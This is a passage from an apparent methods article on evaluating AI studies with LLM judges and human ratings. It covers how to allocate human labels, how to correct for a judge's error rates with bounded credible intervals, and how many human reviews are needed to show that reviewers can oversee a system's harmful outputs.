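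Researchers have to estimate the correlation from a pilot study, and if they overestimate it, the main study will have too few human ratings. The correlation may also vary within a study. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. In such cases, it makes sense to have people rate more of the items on which the model is unreliable. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan uses 33 human ratings for the first half and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101, only slightly more, but a badly unbalanced plan would take 195.

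### Judges with bounded error rates

For yes/no outcomes, such as whether an output is harmful, researchers can model the judge's errors directly. If θ is the true share of harmful outputs, the judge flags a share of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ,

where TPR is the share of harmful outputs that it flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Researchers can solve this for θ once they know the two rates, as in the earlier example with planted false explanations. With few human labels, though, the rates are uncertain, and small errors in them can shift θ a lot.

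*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates all three quantities together but keeps the two error rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled outputs. If people label 20 outputs as harmful and the judge flags 16 of them, its estimated true positive rate has to lie between roughly 67% and 87%. If the judge flags 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%.

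The true rate will sometimes fall outside the limits, which biases the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this because the estimate also varies less from sample to sample. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of the comparable methods. A version that estimates separate rates for different levels of the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative. Because the mean squared error of an average is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, a 9% reduction is equivalent to adding roughly 10% more human labels, and a 30% reduction to adding roughly 40% more. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

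### Four uses and the evidence each needs

| Use | Human data needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting a study | None at first, if a human study follows | The model rejects an idea that would have helped people |
| Ranking candidates | Past human rankings of similar candidates, then a test of the leading ones | Close candidates swap places |
| Estimating a quantity | A random sample in every condition | The human ratings measure the wrong thing |
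| Claiming that people can oversee a system | Verdicts from people like the future overseers, on cases with known answers | The system or the working conditions change |

Piloting a study with a model requires the least evidence that the model responds as people do, because people will still test the designs that do well in the pilot. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reports on an article in which the psychologist Igor Grossmann and co-authors suggested that simulated participants could at least generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm in people. However, an explanation can look useless in a pilot because it contains information the model already has, even if that information is new to people. Testing only the designs that did well would miss this mistake, so it is worth including a few rejected designs in the human study.

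The same precaution helps with ranking. If a model picks three of ten explanation methods for a user study, adding one of the other seven at random gives some idea of whether the model's ranking leaves out useful ones. Past rankings are useful evidence only if the differences between methods in the human results were about as small as those the researcher now expects.

Researchers estimating a quantity, such as the share of users who follow wrong advice, need to use the corrected estimate and compute it separately for each group they want to describe. A correction for the whole sample can be right on average while the model's estimates are too high for novices and too low for experts.

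The claim that people can oversee a system needs the most human evidence because it is about people's mistakes. Suppose a lab wants to show, with 95% confidence, that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of harmful outputs. It needs at least 59 independent human reviews of harmful outputs with no misses, because if the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If one person did all 59 reviews, the results would only show how that person performs.

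Model judges can reduce this number only if their misses help predict human misses. A model judge that catches every harmful output gives the same verdict each time, so its verdicts don't correlate with human misses and the corrected estimate is just the human average. The lab would also have to repeat the human reviews after training the system further, because the new outputs might mislead people in ways the old ones didn't.
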